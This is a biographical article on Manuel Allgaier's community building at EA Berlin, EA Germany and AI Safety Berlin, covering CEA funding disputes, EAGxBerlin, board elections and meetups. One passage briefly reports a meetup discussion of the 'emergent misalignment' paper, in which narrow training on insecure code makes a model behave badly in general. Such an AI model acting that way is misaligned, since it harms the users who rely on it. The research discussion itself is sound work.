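# Manuel Allgaier: from EA Berlin and EA Germany to AI safety community building

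## How did Manuel Allgaier come to run EA Berlin, and who paid for it?

Manuel Allgaier is a German community organiser who ran the effective altruism group in Berlin from 2019 to 2021 and now works on AI safety in the same city. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Caviola's *Effective altruism* describes it as both a philosophy and a social movement. The social side depends on people who host meetups, welcome newcomers and organise conferences. Many of them are unpaid, but Allgaier did this work full-time with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and conferences worldwide.

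The dates below are the ones Allgaier gives on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site:

- 2019–21: Director of EA Berlin, the city's local group
- 2021–22: Director of EA Germany, the national body
- 2022: event lead of EAGxBerlin, a conference that local organisers ran with CEA's support

In a newer profile, Allgaier also lists current work on AI Safety Berlin, a network of people in the city who work on AI safety, and on a "matching tool".

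Before this, according to the same account, Allgaier studied environmental science, economics and IT, worked in sustainability consulting and charity management, and spent time in Phnom Penh and Amsterdam. Allgaier names no university, employer or year for any of it, and does not explain in either profile how the first contact with EA came about.

### What a Community Building Grant pays for

Allgaier describes the Berlin money simply as a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA's programme for city and national groups was Community Building Grants, which made its first awards in 2018. *EA Community Building Grants* (CEA, 2019) puts the typical award at $5,000 to $100,000 and emphasises groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time, paid organisers. CEA assessed applicants' plans over roughly two to three months and funded successful groups for a set amount of staff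 time. EA Oxford's grant, for instance, had just been renewed to cover 1.6 full-time posts for a year, and EA Sweden's to cover 0.6 of a post for three months.

In *My experience as a full time EA community builder in NYC*, a New York grantee says the grant provided a salary, a network of fellow organisers who met at retreats and online, and one-to-one support from the programme's manager. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) funded organisers because it believed that local groups introduce people to EA ideas well and that full-time staff make them better at it. In an undated advert for a manager to run the programme, CEA cited Oxford, Stanford and London as groups that paid organisers had strengthened, and said that more than half of its priority locations still had no paid organisers.

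In October 2019, the year Allgaier started, CEA raised its standard for new grants. It expected to award only $50,000 to $100,000 in new money before the end of the year, which at the programme's usual grant sizes could mean funding a single group. CEA wanted to concentrate on the grants with the most impact, was looking for a new chief executive, and had raised slightly less than it had hoped. Allgaier gives only the year, so the Berlin application may have come before or after the change. It succeeded, as did every application Allgaier made to CEA between 2019 and 2022.

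### The group in Berlin

In an undated comment written while he was coordinating the group, Allgaier said it had about 30 regulars, about 200 people who had come to at least one event and about 500 followers, including both students and professionals. The group held weekly meetups, monthly speaker evenings, socials and retreats. About ten members studied or worked on AI-related subjects and were interested in AI safety.

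Allgaier also said it was a weakness that the remaining members had little personal contact with EA organisations, because most of the keenest members had left to work at them in Britain or the United States. To remedy this, he invited travelling EAs to Berlin and offered to arrange meetups, introductions and a couch or a hostel.

According to *An EA's guide to Berlin* (MartinBerlin, Werdermann and Milli, 2023), most other German groups centre on universities, whereas Berlin's mixes students with professionals in EA and non-EA jobs. A separate attempt to build a student group in the city also attracted non-students. The organisers' post-mortem, *EA Berlin University Group*, reports that their introductory course was their most successful activity and that a high share of the people who took it were not students.

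The guide, which Allgaier contributed to, also has the most careful figures for the group's size. They date from November 2023, two years after he stopped being director.

| Level of involvement | Estimate | How the guide's writers arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Generally interested in EA | 200–260 | 60–80% of the members of the group's Telegram chat |
| Engaged enough for admission to an EAGx | about 160 | People accepted to EAGxBerlin 2023 who named Berlin as their nearest city |
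| Working at an EA organisation, or similarly engaged | 50–60 | About 50 members of the coworking space TEAMWORK, plus an allowance for people who rarely go there |
| Volunteer event organisers | about 10 | People who organise events on a monthly basis |

Allgaier's earlier numbers measure other things (attendance, followers), so comparing the two sets cannot show whether the group grew under a paid director. Both point to a few dozen committed people and a few hundred who were less involved.

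Allgaier has kept organising without pay. He announced monthly meetups in late 2022, and in March 2026 he and Milli signed an EA Berlin invitation in *How to fundraise € 110,000,000 for effective charities*.

On 21 March 2025, Allgaier proposed "actually local groups" on the EA Forum, arguing that a city group is not local enough. Crossing Berlin or London to see another member often takes 30 to 45 minutes or more, which is too long for a quick lunch or an afternoon walk. People who live ten minutes apart could meet far more often if they knew about each other. The forum already had a members' map for finding people nearby, but most Berliners had entered only "Berlin", so the map placed them all in the city centre.

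Allgaier asked readers to spend 30 seconds giving a more exact location on the map, accurate to within 300 metres, using a postcode or nearby station but never a full address. They were then to take one to five minutes to add a photo and a line about their interests, and to pass the post on. If they felt like it, they could also set a time and place and invite five or more people without waiting for an organiser. Allgaier wrote that the worst that could happen was that people declined. Allgaier also offered to co-organise lunches on the same terms, and hoped that people choosing a flat would use the map too, so that clusters of shared flats might form.

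The post earned 100 points on the forum. One reader updated a location and suggested that in Britain the first half of a postcode was about precise enough. Another recommended an online group for people with no EA neighbours. No commenter reported a new neighbourhood group, so there is more evidence that people liked the idea than that it worked. The idea has the advantage of needing no budget, and by then EA Berlin had no paid organiser.

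### The paid post that fell through

In the winter of 2022–23, a hiring round for an "EA Berlin Community Manager" had reached its top candidates when it became clear that CEA would not fund the position, and it was dropped. Allgaier and CEA later gave conflicting explanations in the same forum thread.

Allgaier, who had left paid EA work in 2022 and lost nothing personally, wrote in 2023 that CEA had withdrawn money it had already committed. Allgaier had heard that the main reason was that CEA gave city groups a lower priority after cases of sexual harassment in the movement became public that February, but added that there might be other reasons. Allgaier found this especially unfortunate for Berlin. To Allgaier's knowledge, none of the cases had happened in Germany, and both German and international organisers considered the German community unusually healthy.

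Allgaier understood why funders hesitated, thought it fair to give groups less when less money was available, and saw a strong case for favouring groups built around a cause or a career over general EA groups. But it seemed wrong to Allgaier that the seventh-largest city group in the movement, with "100s of engaged members", could not get money for even a part-time organiser. By the guide's count later that year, "hundreds" overstated the number of engaged members but was about right for everyone interested.

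Jesse Rothman replied for CEA and disputed both main points. He wrote that CEA had made no commitment to fund the post and that the harassment cases had no part in its decision. By his account, CEA welcomed a hiring round when EA Germany raised the idea in autumn 2022, but warned that this did not guarantee funding and that the bar for another full-time post in Germany would be quite high. Then FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. As hiring continued after November, CEA told the organisers that funding had become less likely. It eventually decided that, given how much it was already spending on German groups, the money might do more good in a new country or region.

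Rothman's account of whether CEA had promised the money deserves more weight than Allgaier's, because Rothman wrote on behalf of the organisation that made the decision and set out a sequence of conversations, while Allgaier was passing on what others had said. The point about existing spending is also plausible, since EA Germany reports that it had grown to the equivalent of four full-time staff in 2023. However, CEA had an obvious interest in keeping the harassment cases out of the story, and neither side quoted from the correspondence. The candidates' surprise is consistent with either account, because the organisers may have received CEA's warnings without passing them on.

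### Who else would have paid?

Allgaier concluded from the episode that relying wholly on CEA was riskier than it had seemed, and that city and national groups should give higher priority to finding other funders. Rothman agreed that this was worth considering.

In a later comment, Allgaier applied the point to EA Germany and raised a concern beyond losing the money. Allgaier was grateful that CEA had approved every application, but still found it "at times challenging" to build an organisation for about 500 active people that depended on one foundation, whose constraints might differ from its own. Allgaier praised Rob Gledhill, who managed the grants at the time, for handling the dilemma well, but held that "even a great grant maker can not replace funding diversification". The comment was part of a discussion about who gets into EA conferences. Allgaier thought German organisers might admit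 some people whom CEA would turn away, and an organisation with other income can more easily disagree with CEA about this.

Allgaier has given similar advice to individuals. When people began to plan around the money that a stock-market listing of the AI company Anthropic might bring, Allgaier urged great caution about career moves that are hard to reverse. Allgaier recalled that many people, perhaps hundreds, had left their jobs to start AI safety organisations, counting on FTX's money.

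EA Berlin's dependence on institutional funders was normal for a regional EA group. Shantyka, Herbert and Schwartz, who run or ran EA groups in Sweden, the Netherlands and New York, reported in March 2024 that most regional EA organisations got 70 to 100% of their income from such funders, usually in grants of six to twelve months. Many of CEA's grants paid a named person's salary, plus a small running budget based on the number of staff. A group funded this way has little chance to save, so one rejected grant application can end its paid work.

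Finding a second funder in 2023 would have been difficult. The obvious candidate was the EA Infrastructure Fund, which also pays for community building, but by November it was short of money. So was the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In *CEA is fundraising, and funding constrained*, an appeal for 2024, CEA expected a gap of $3.6 million and listed an organiser in Boston whom it would have liked to fund, at about $110,000, but could not. Both funders also relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, so a group with a grant from each would still have depended on one donor's view of community building.

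Members were another possible source of money. Allgaier once suggested that they could largely pay for shared living and working spaces in Berlin, which would then not depend on donors. A salary would be harder for them to fund. CEA's grants at the time started at about $60,000 a year, or about $375 for each of the roughly 160 Berliners engaged enough for an EAGx. Many of them already give to charity and might reasonably prefer to fund malaria nets.

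Other groups' experience has since supported Allgaier's advice, but a group has to act on it while its main grant is still running, and this takes time that the grant was meant to fund for community work. *The reality of long-term EA community building*, by Brennan and Anthony, describes how EA Barcelona lost its only funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund, in late 2025. The group applied to Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors, and was turned down. It also approached Coefficient Giving and CEA, and looked into crowdfunding and individual gifts. None of these offered stable pay for 2026, and the group went back to volunteers. Groups in Poland, the Philippines and New Zealand had done better after similar cuts in 2023. Poland combined local grants with support from Open Philanthropy, and the other two secured bridging grants from Meta Charity Funders. All three had early warning. EA Barcelona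 had little, and Brennan and Anthony regret having put so much into events and so little into relationships with funders.

EA Berlin, meanwhile, carried on. Its undated description of itself, *Effective Altruism Berlin*, advertises events on at least one evening in most weeks, about as often as Allgaier described when he was coordinator. This is some evidence that a large group can keep meeting without a paid organiser. It is weaker evidence about the slower work a paid organiser has time for, such as advising people one by one.

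The choice of funders has since narrowed. In *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, Naomi N (2026) announced in March that EA Funds would take over evaluating these grants from CEA's groups team. EA Funds houses the EA Infrastructure Fund and has been part of CEA since the summer of 2025. EA Germany is one of the eleven groups still on the programme, which remains closed to new groups. If EA Berlin wanted a paid organiser again, it could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, whose next head will most likely also manage the Community Building Grants.

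## What did directing EA Germany involve, and who took over?

When Allgaier moved from the Berlin group to the national level, the name EA Germany covered two separate structures. One was a registered association with a volunteer board. The other was a single organiser, Allgaier, who had a national Community Building Grant and worked independently of the association from 2020 to 2022.

Allgaier dates the directorship to 2021–22, but the association dates the start of the post to 2020. Somebody else may have held the grant that year, while Allgaier was still directing EA Berlin. But the association describes only one person on the grant throughout, so its dates may be imprecise. Neither account names an earlier holder or gives the months in which Allgaier started and finished.

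### The association and the independent organiser

German organisers founded the association as Netzwerk für Effektiven Altruismus Deutschland (NEAD) at a retreat in Cologne on 5 October 2019. According to NEAD's *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network*, the Effective Altruism Foundation had coordinated community building in Germany until about a year earlier, when it withdrew to focus on research. To fill this gap, the association planned to pair members for career coaching, train local group leaders and build a website with a calendar of every EA event in the country. It was still looking for money to do this professionally.

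Allgaier was one of nine people on the association's first team while working full-time for EA Berlin. NEAD described him as particularly interested in organising retreats, giving one-to-one career advice and "building networking systems". The later split between the association and the national organiser was therefore one of money and oversight, between people who knew each other well.

By late 2021 the association had taken on administrative work. It became the legal employer of people funded by outside grants, handled money for local groups and hired a part-time operations associate using its own Community Building Grant. Effektiv Spenden, which raises money for effective charities, ran the German EA website.

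Allgaier's profiles do not describe the director's duties, so this division of labour is the best guide to them. Since others handled payroll and the website, the director probably handled events, advice to individuals and contact with the local groups. In late 2022, about 50 volunteers ran about 25 local groups, including university groups. A year later, Tegeler and Gruban (2023) counted more than 300 people regularly involved in local groups in *EA Germany's Mid-Year Update 2023*. This is compatible with Allgaier's estimate of about 500 active people, since some of them never go to a local group.

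One organiser could not meet many of these people regularly, and EAs disagreed about whether a national body was worth funding. In the summer of 2022, a co-founder of the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote an unpublished paper called "EA national groups are a solution in search of a problem". In *EA Germany's Strategy for 2025*, Tegeler (2025) was still unsure how a national group could add the most value. Such a group works in only one country, so it operates at a smaller scale than CEA, and it lacks the regular meetings through which local groups build trust.

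### EAGxBerlin 2022

Allgaier's best-documented work from this period is EAGxBerlin 2022, which he led. It took place from 16 to 18 September at the Urania, a science venue, and was the first EAGx in Berlin in five years. The organisers planned for 500 to 1,000 people. After a reception and career fair on Friday evening, the programme ran from 10 am to 10 pm on Saturday and Sunday. There were talks, workshops and plenty of time for one-to-one conversations with recruiters, funders and possible collaborators. Everything was in English and in person. The organisers also advertised informal coworking and meetups for the days before and after.

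Allgaier reports about 900 attendees, more than 400 of them from Germany, and an average rating of 8.7 out of 10. Attendance was similar to that of CEA's own London conference before the pandemic. He had heard that some smaller EAGx conferences scored above 9, so the rating was good but not exceptional. It also doesn't measure how many people later changed jobs or gave more to charity. The association has run the conference every year since, and by 2025 EAGxBerlin was one of five annual EAGx events.

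One session, a talk by Sana Al-Badri on personal finance and sustainable investing, caused an argument that continued into the following year. Al-Badri co-founded SageWealth, a Berlin investment company that sells portfolios of exchange-traded funds and gives free financial advice. Its founders defended the business in a long EA Forum post, Vega and Al-Badri's *EAs should 'invest to give'* (2023). They argued that EAs who invest their savings can donate more later, and that many need guidance before they will start. They also said they planned to put most of the proceeds from any sale of the company into effective charities and start-ups. The forum's *Personal finance* index lists the post with a date of 14 February 2023 and a score of −57.

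Patrick Gruban, by then co-director of EA Germany, had encouraged the founders to publish. Writing in a personal capacity, he nevertheless replied that it had been wrong to give SageWealth a stage at three EA conferences. The company had given one talk, in Berlin, and attended career fairs at two EA Global conferences. Gruban objected mainly that the founders were mixing an intention to donate with the sale of a product, when cheaper products of the same kind existed. He also noted that the post defended nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, while the company's website listed both among "the worst offenders".

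Allgaier had read all the participant feedback, which showed that the talk was among the more controversial sessions. It had helped some participants, mainly newcomers to investing, but its critics included people who knew the subject better. Allgaier did not claim to know the products well enough to judge them. He agreed with the critics that EAGx conferences and the forum were probably poor places to advertise them, unless the company also gave the reasons not to buy and described competitors' alternatives. But he thought that many EAs underestimate the benefits of investing, and he was glad to have the founders in the community. He suggested that they write about investing and about their company in separate posts.

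The founders replied that 95% of the talk had been educational, that they had applied to the conferences and got in, and that no guidelines existed on how a company should behave there. They changed the website to match the post. They had expected the split in the feedback, because people who already know how to invest do not need their service.

That is a reasonable explanation, but it also supports Gruban's objection, because beginners are the least able to compare prices. On savings of €10,000, SageWealth charged €99 a year, including the underlying funds' fees. By Vega and Al-Badri's own figures, buying such funds directly would cost €15–30 a year on the same sum, plus €3–10 per trade. An educational talk can bring in customers even if it mentions the product only at the end. The founders were right about the missing guidelines, though, and Allgaier's comment leaves open whether the organisers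 should have turned the talk down.

### From one organiser to an employed team

In May 2022, the association elected a new board, which decided to apply for three Community Building Grants to fund two co-directors and a project manager, in addition to the existing operations associate. Sarah Tegeler, who had worked for cultural and social foundations, started as co-director in September, the month of EAGxBerlin. At the conference, the association collected 133 wishes and expectations from about 70 members. Gruban, an entrepreneur and volunteer organiser from Munich, had not yet received an offer by then and started in November. The project manager was due to follow in January 2023.

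In the same year, the association renamed itself Effektiver Altruismus Deutschland (EAD). It also took over the German EA website and newsletter from Effektiv Spenden. This takeover increased the number of newsletter subscribers from 350 to more than 4,000.

In December the co-directors said that funding for two more roles had been promised but was not yet final, and they were already recruiting a community manager for Berlin. If the Berlin post was one of the two, their statement gives some support to Allgaier's later claim that CEA had withdrawn money it had committed. The statement also fits CEA's reply that it had never guaranteed the funding.

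Tegeler and Gruban took over Allgaier's title, but their job was different. Allgaier had been a single grant-holder outside the association's control, whereas the co-directors were employees of the association, answerable to a board that could replace them. They soon had a staff, and by September 2023 they reported five employees and about 160 career conversations in the first half of that year. They had also spoken to organisers from all 27 local groups.

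It is unclear why Allgaier did not join the new team. He stopped paid EA work in 2022 and took a career break, but neither he nor the association says whether he applied to be a co-director or whether the board's decision was related to his leaving.

| Period | Who led EA Germany | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not named in either account | Independent organiser on a CEA grant |
| 2021–22 | Allgaier | Independent organiser on a CEA grant |
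| September–November 2022 | Tegeler | Co-director employed by the association |
| November 2022 to about the end of 2024 | Tegeler and Gruban | Co-directors employed by the association |
| About the end of 2024 to 2026 | Tegeler | Director employed by the association |
| From 2026 | Niels Doehring | Director employed by the association |

Gruban probably left around November 2024. This is an estimate based on his writing in June 2025 that he had been co-director "for two years", and Tegeler alone signed the strategy published in April 2025. That strategy narrowed the organisation's work to fewer, more committed people, and Tegeler handed regular support for local groups and the running of the introductory course to CEA. The last retreat for group organisers had attracted only 16 participants, compared with 20 to 30 in earlier years.

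Doehring, a former neuroscientist, took the post after organising EAGxBerlin 2025. He had recently moved to Berlin, and he and Milli announced more in-person events there in their invitation to an evening about his plans. EA Germany was thus taking on some of the work that a paid organiser might have done for EA Berlin, which no longer expected to have one.

### Should members elect the board?

Allgaier has defended oversight by an elected board, which the co-directors worked under and he had not. In the 2022 essay *Nonprofit boards are weird*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that boards combine great power with unclear responsibility and almost no accountability. In an undated reply, *What about democratically elected non-profit boards?*, Allgaier pointed out that most national EA organisations with paid staff are registered associations whose members elect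 the board every one or two years and can remove board members who do badly.

Allgaier conceded that the average member often knows too little to judge a board member's performance, and that elections sometimes favour popular and charismatic candidates over the best ones. He still thought, with "medium confidence", that elections were the best option for national EA groups, and asked whether other charities with clearly defined members or beneficiaries should try them. One respondent described a possible compromise used by a student housing cooperative. Residents elected six of the eight board members, and two outside institutions appointed the others, who brought experience and taught the younger ones.

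The association's first rules restricted the vote to keep out uninformed voters. New members had to pass two short interviews, and only "coordinators", who committed themselves to specific pieces of work, could vote in the general assembly. A later comment in *How do your EA groups choose their directors* describes a wider electorate, in which more than 100 members elect the board and the board hires the director. Most of the community still had no vote, since the 108 members in 2023 were about a fifth of the 500 active people Allgaier had estimated.

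Gruban came to the opposite view after working under such a board. *Don't Panic About Democracy in EA* (Herbert and Bækkelie, 2025) had presented EA Norway as evidence that elections don't have to slow an organisation down. Norway's 300 paying members receive financial and strategic documents at least a week before they vote, and an election committee looks for candidates and recommends a board. Both practices address the drawbacks Allgaier had conceded.

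Gruban replied in June 2025 that general assemblies in Germany had taken more work than governing charities without members, and had produced little significant input into decisions. He thought a hand-picked board might notice risks sooner and fill gaps in its skills more easily. EA Germany's programmes were also aimed mainly at newcomers, so its voters were not the people it served. Gruban worried most that a membership organisation would find it hard to close down if its members' time and money could do more good elsewhere.

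These objections are strong where an assembly is expected to shape strategy, but Allgaier's argument rests only on the power to replace a board. The events of 2022 also suggest that elections in Germany made some difference. Within months of its election, the new board had applied for the grants that turned a volunteer association with one part-time employee into the main national organisation. It is impossible to know whether a hand-picked board would have done the same.

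### Who decides who may attend?

Allgaier has also argued for limits on organisers' discretion. CEA handles admissions to its EA Global conferences, according to its *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, but local organisers run many other events. In a forum discussion no earlier than late June 2026, Allgaier accepted that organisers of private events should invite whomever they want, but thought this rule insufficient for major community events.

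Allgaier wrote that when he ran events under the EA name, he had admitted people he disliked or felt unsure about. Rejecting them would have felt wrong unless other organisers had at least reviewed the decision and, where possible, heard the applicant's side. He objected that organisers make many such decisions in confidence, and that the people affected may never learn the reason. He knew of at least one person an American organiser had rejected who, he thought, would probably have been accepted by the average German organiser. He did not want to break with CEA over this, and thought German organisers could cooperate with it wherever possible while still making their own decisions.

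CEA had set out its side in November 2022, when Labenz (2022) wrote in *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* that the programmes exist to improve the world rather than to serve the EA community for its own sake, so some committed people will be disappointed. EA Global, for example, is mostly for people facing different decisions from those of someone who works in an ordinary job and donates, although Labenz acknowledged that CEA would not exist without such donors. EAGx events have broader admission standards and serve about twice as many people. CEA also declined to discuss individual applications in public, and worried that explaining its decisions in detail would help applicants game the system.

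The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a second organiser can review a rejection in private without publishing the criteria or admitting everyone who is committed to EA. Allgaier's other safeguard, asking the applicant for their version, is harder to apply because it may reveal who complained if the reason for the rejection is a confidential complaint.

Allgaier has also raised the concern that newcomers may hope an experienced organiser will help them find a job, which makes it harder to refuse unwanted attention from that organiser. In a discussion of a ban on flirting with newcomers for a set number of weeks, he asked whether the ban should instead last as long as the difference in power does. He added that the problem arises even if the newcomer is mistaken in believing the organiser has that power.

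Allgaier is more permissive about the use of the EA name. He wants people to start projects without waiting for permission, but recommends that anyone using the name in public first tell CEA or a paid local organiser and ask what to consider. Newcomers may overlook risks to other EA organisations, though Allgaier warns against overestimating those risks. If there is a problem, the project can go ahead under another name, or start small with people who will give honest feedback.

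## What has Allgaier done and said about AI safety since 2022?

After leaving paid EA work in 2022, Allgaier took a career break "to explore some longtermist & AI Safety ideas" and to work on private projects. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a moral priority, and AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. He wrote this in a profile that probably dates from 2023, and he does not say when the break ended. In a November 2023 forum post listed under Allgaier's name, Milli announced a repeat of a role-play about AI risk held at EAGxBerlin.

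Allgaier's newer profile lists two current projects, AI Safety Berlin and a "matching tool". He does not explain what the tool matches, and AI Safety Berlin's event announcements do not mention it. This is a guess, but the tool may continue his older interest in helping people find each other, which also lay behind his 2025 proposal for neighbourhood groups.

### How AI Safety Berlin works

The people in AI Safety Berlin work on research, policy and field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and connecting them. In 2023 Allgaier saw a strong case for funding groups focused on a single cause over general EA groups, and AI Safety Berlin is one. It still overlaps with EA Berlin, whose members it has invited to its events, and it has held a hackathon at TEAMWORK, the EA coworking space.

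The network holds open meetups in the evening. A typical one was AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Meetup* in early 2025, whose announcement was signed "Guy & Manuel". Doors opened at 19:15, and at 19:45 Markov, a Berlin-based researcher from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, spoke about recent developments in AI. At 20:30 anyone could make an announcement or pitch a topic, and people then talked in small groups until about 22:30. Newcomers were welcome, and the organisers pointed them to introductory reading on the network's website.

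Other meetups were more technical. In March 2025 AI Safety Berlin chose to discuss the "emergent misalignment" paper, which found that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. In July, according to an announcement by GuyP, Guy presented his own work for a task force on protecting future AI models from the most powerful attackers.

Specialists may get less out of events with a mixed audience. By May 2025 there was also an invitation-only meetup for professionals. In *AI Governance Berlin*, Allgaier and Hecker say they opened it with introductions rather than a talk. Guests could ask for career advice or feedback on an idea, and could suggest other people to invite.

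The network also offers shared desks during the day. At AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk*, visitors worked for free from 10:00 to 17:00 in a central coworking space and paid about €10 for lunch at a nearby canteen. In 2026 the network rented desks at CIC Berlin, next to a centre run by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies. The programme for *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC* added introductions before lunch and a talk or workshop afterwards.

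Allgaier shares the work with several others, most of whom appear in the announcements only by first name. Alex and Trevor host the lunches with him and answer questions about renting desks, and Julian signed one of the CIC invitations. No announcement lists a founder, a founding date or an outside funder. The network pays for visitors' desks, but it is unclear where the money comes from or whether anyone draws a salary. It is therefore impossible to tell whether AI Safety Berlin depends on a single funder, a situation Allgaier found difficult at EA Germany.

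| Date | Event | Organisers or hosts named | People recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Open meetup with Markov | Guy, Allgaier | 43 |
| By May 2025 | Invitation-only AI governance meetup | Allgaier, Janis Hecker | Not known |
| June 2025 (announced) | AI Futures Forum | AI Safety Berlin, BlueDot Impact | Not known |
| July 2025 | Open meetup on securing AI models | Guy | Not known |
| Before the move to CIC | Lunch and coworking at Machwerk | Allgaier, Alex, Trevor | 9 |
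| Spring 2026 | Lunch, coworking and talk at CIC | Allgaier, Alex, Trevor | 32 registered |
| 2026 | Europe 2031 evening at the Hertie School | Allgaier, Shikhar | 206 |

The AI Futures Forum was a daytime event by AI Safety Berlin and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. In the announcement, the two organisations argued that AI safety needs strong communities in "AI Middle Power" countries like Germany as well as in San Francisco, London and Brussels. They planned two hours of short talks and group discussions, followed by lunch and three hours with no fixed programme.

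The number of guests at the lunches seems to depend on the programme. Nine people came to Machwerk and 15 to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace*, while 32 registered for its *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI*. ControlAI campaigns for laws to prevent human extinction from AI. More than 100 British lawmakers supported it, and it was expanding to Germany.

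### The Europe 2031 evening

The best-attended event on record is AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right*, held in 2026 at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin. The network organised it with the Hertie AI Policy Initiative, a student group. The event was about *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe has become too weak, economically and politically, to pay for its welfare systems or hold the EU together. *Europe 2031* argues that avoiding this would take "the most ambitious political agenda in the history of post-war Europe". The scenario had already appeared in the *Guardian*, *The Economist* and *Die Zeit*.

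The organisers asked guests to read at least the ten-minute summary beforehand so the evening could begin with questions instead of a lecture. Guests could submit questions online from 18:30. At 19:00 Philip Fox, a co-author who works on European AI policy at KIRA, took questions on the scenario's assumptions and on how Europe might avoid it. AI Safety Berlin had first announced only Fox, but a second co-author, Maximilian Negele, joined later.

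At 19:45 the audience moved to tables hosted by the two co-authors and by people working in AI safety and policy. These discussions lasted until 21:30, more than twice as long as the question session, and open networking followed. The organisers provided 100 pretzels and advised guests to eat beforehand, because they could not provide dinner for about 200 people.

The format suits field-building because most people at a table can speak, while few in a hall of 200 get to ask a question. A student can also meet someone who already has the kind of job they want. The format needs enough knowledgeable hosts, which a network of practitioners can supply more easily than a student group.

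The event page gives the attendance as "206 Went". The same counter shows people as "Going" before an event, so the figure may include some who registered but did not attend. It is still nearly five times the figure for the early 2025 meetup. This is good evidence that many people in Berlin wanted to discuss AI policy, but weaker evidence that the network had grown, because a widely reported scenario and a university partner probably brought in many of the guests. The figure also does not show how many people were new to the subject, came back, or later changed careers. The organisers would need to survey the same people some months later to find out, and they have published no such survey.

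### Did Germany lack a home for AI safety before 2026?

AI Safety Berlin works in one city, while Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) aims to cover the whole country. The mathematician Jessica Pu Wang started SAIGE in January 2026. Before then, according to Foresight Institute's profile of her, Germany "lacked a dedicated home for AI safety talent and research".

SAIGE's main activity is a three-month online incubator for people in cities without a local group. It received 69 mentorship applications for spring 2026 and accepted 22. Nearly 300 people registered for its launch event. SAIGE also reports helping to set up groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. It would like to hold a national retreat for local leaders every six months, but this depends on funding. At the time, Wang was paying for everything herself.

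The Foresight Institute's claim is too strong if a "home" means a place where people interested in AI safety could meet and find collaborators. Berlin had open meetups by early 2025, with local researchers among the speakers. SAIGE itself also mentions AI Safety Saarland, whose founder now leads SAIGE's technical work and whose research incubator was the model for the national one. The claim is more plausible if "home" means a national organisation with its own training programme. AI Safety Berlin offers contacts and a desk, but its events don't replace three months of supervised research.

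The Foresight Institute also has a reason to stress the gap, since it supports Wang with a fellowship. But Jonathan Mannhart, who organises a local group, agrees that Germany very much needs a better network and more effective coordination. He thinks SAIGE is probably the best German project of its kind. Several local groups can be active while no one is responsible for the areas they don't cover.

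The state has since become involved. Wang's fundraising appeal, Manifund's *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day*, cites the announcement of a German AI security institute on 9 June 2026 as a reason her event is especially timely. She expected about 230 guests, with the Foresight Institute as co-host. If the new institute hires researchers, people who enter the field through Berlin's meetups or SAIGE's incubator may find it easier to stay in Germany. At EA Berlin, Allgaier had seen most of the keenest members leave for jobs in Britain or the United States.

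### Views on AI

Allgaier has not published an extended argument about AI. He has stated his views in short comments, often in reply to other people's posts, so they deserve less weight than a worked-out position would.

Allgaier's earliest statement on AI safety in this period is probably his reply to *Why not just boycott LLMs?*, a post apparently from 2023. Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The post compared a boycott to veganism, which had begun with very few people and grown. Its writer, who lives in Germany, wanted to slow the race between AI companies and thought EAs should act before employers and universities expected everyone to use these tools.

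Allgaier answered that a boycott would not spread, because the tools give people too great an advantage in some jobs and are too easy to use in secret. He guessed that at most 1–10% of a population would take part, and that those who did would be "in a much worse position to work on AI Safety". The proposal was less demanding than his answer suggests, because it also allowed people to use the tools sparingly or adopt them late. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a 2026 forum post, discusses a narrower boycott, of ChatGPT alone, which the writer Rutger Bregman had compared to the Montgomery bus boycott. This version avoids more of Allgaier's objection, because people who switch to a competing chatbot lose little at work. However, they also do little to slow AI development as a whole, which was the purpose of the original proposal.

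In May 2024, *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?* (Gooen, 2024) listed a dozen claims that OpenAI seemed to be making at once, such as that its technology would transform the world and that it was not dangerous. Gooen advised readers to ignore the messages and look at the company's behaviour, which he thought resembled that of an ordinary fast-growing start-up. Allgaier agreed, commenting that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seemed to lack a consistent set of beliefs and to say whatever was most useful at the time, more so than executives at Anthropic or DeepMind. The wording was probably not Allgaier's own, because a nearly identical comment on the EA Forum copy of the post credits someone else, whom a reply identifies as Lukas Gloor.

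The discussion below that copy of *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?* also contains the best case against this view. One reader complained that Gooen had cited no sources. Others pointed out that Altman had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and that OpenAI had a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. In the LessWrong discussion of the same piece, a reader added that in 2015 Altman had described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

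Another reader objected that a person with a nuanced view who tells different audiences different parts of it can look as inconsistent as an opportunist. Gooen accepted that the post needed sources but still found OpenAI's safety commitments vague. Without a systematic comparison of Altman's statements, Allgaier's judgement of his character remains an impression. The advice to watch actions does not depend on that judgement, although actions can also be ambiguous. For example, adopting a safety framework shows little about a company's commitment to safety until the company has to give something up to follow it.

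Allgaier has made a few small donations through Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. In 2024 he gave $22 to Apart Research, which helps people start AI safety research, and $100 towards an office for AI safety researchers in Serbia. He gave another $300 to a career programme and an EA group in Latvia. He explained that the $22 was part of a deal for an event ticket and that he usually donates at the end of the year, so these gifts are a poor guide to his giving as a whole. In 2026 he wrote that, after a disputed hiring decision, Manifund had become practically unusable for many EA charities and donors.

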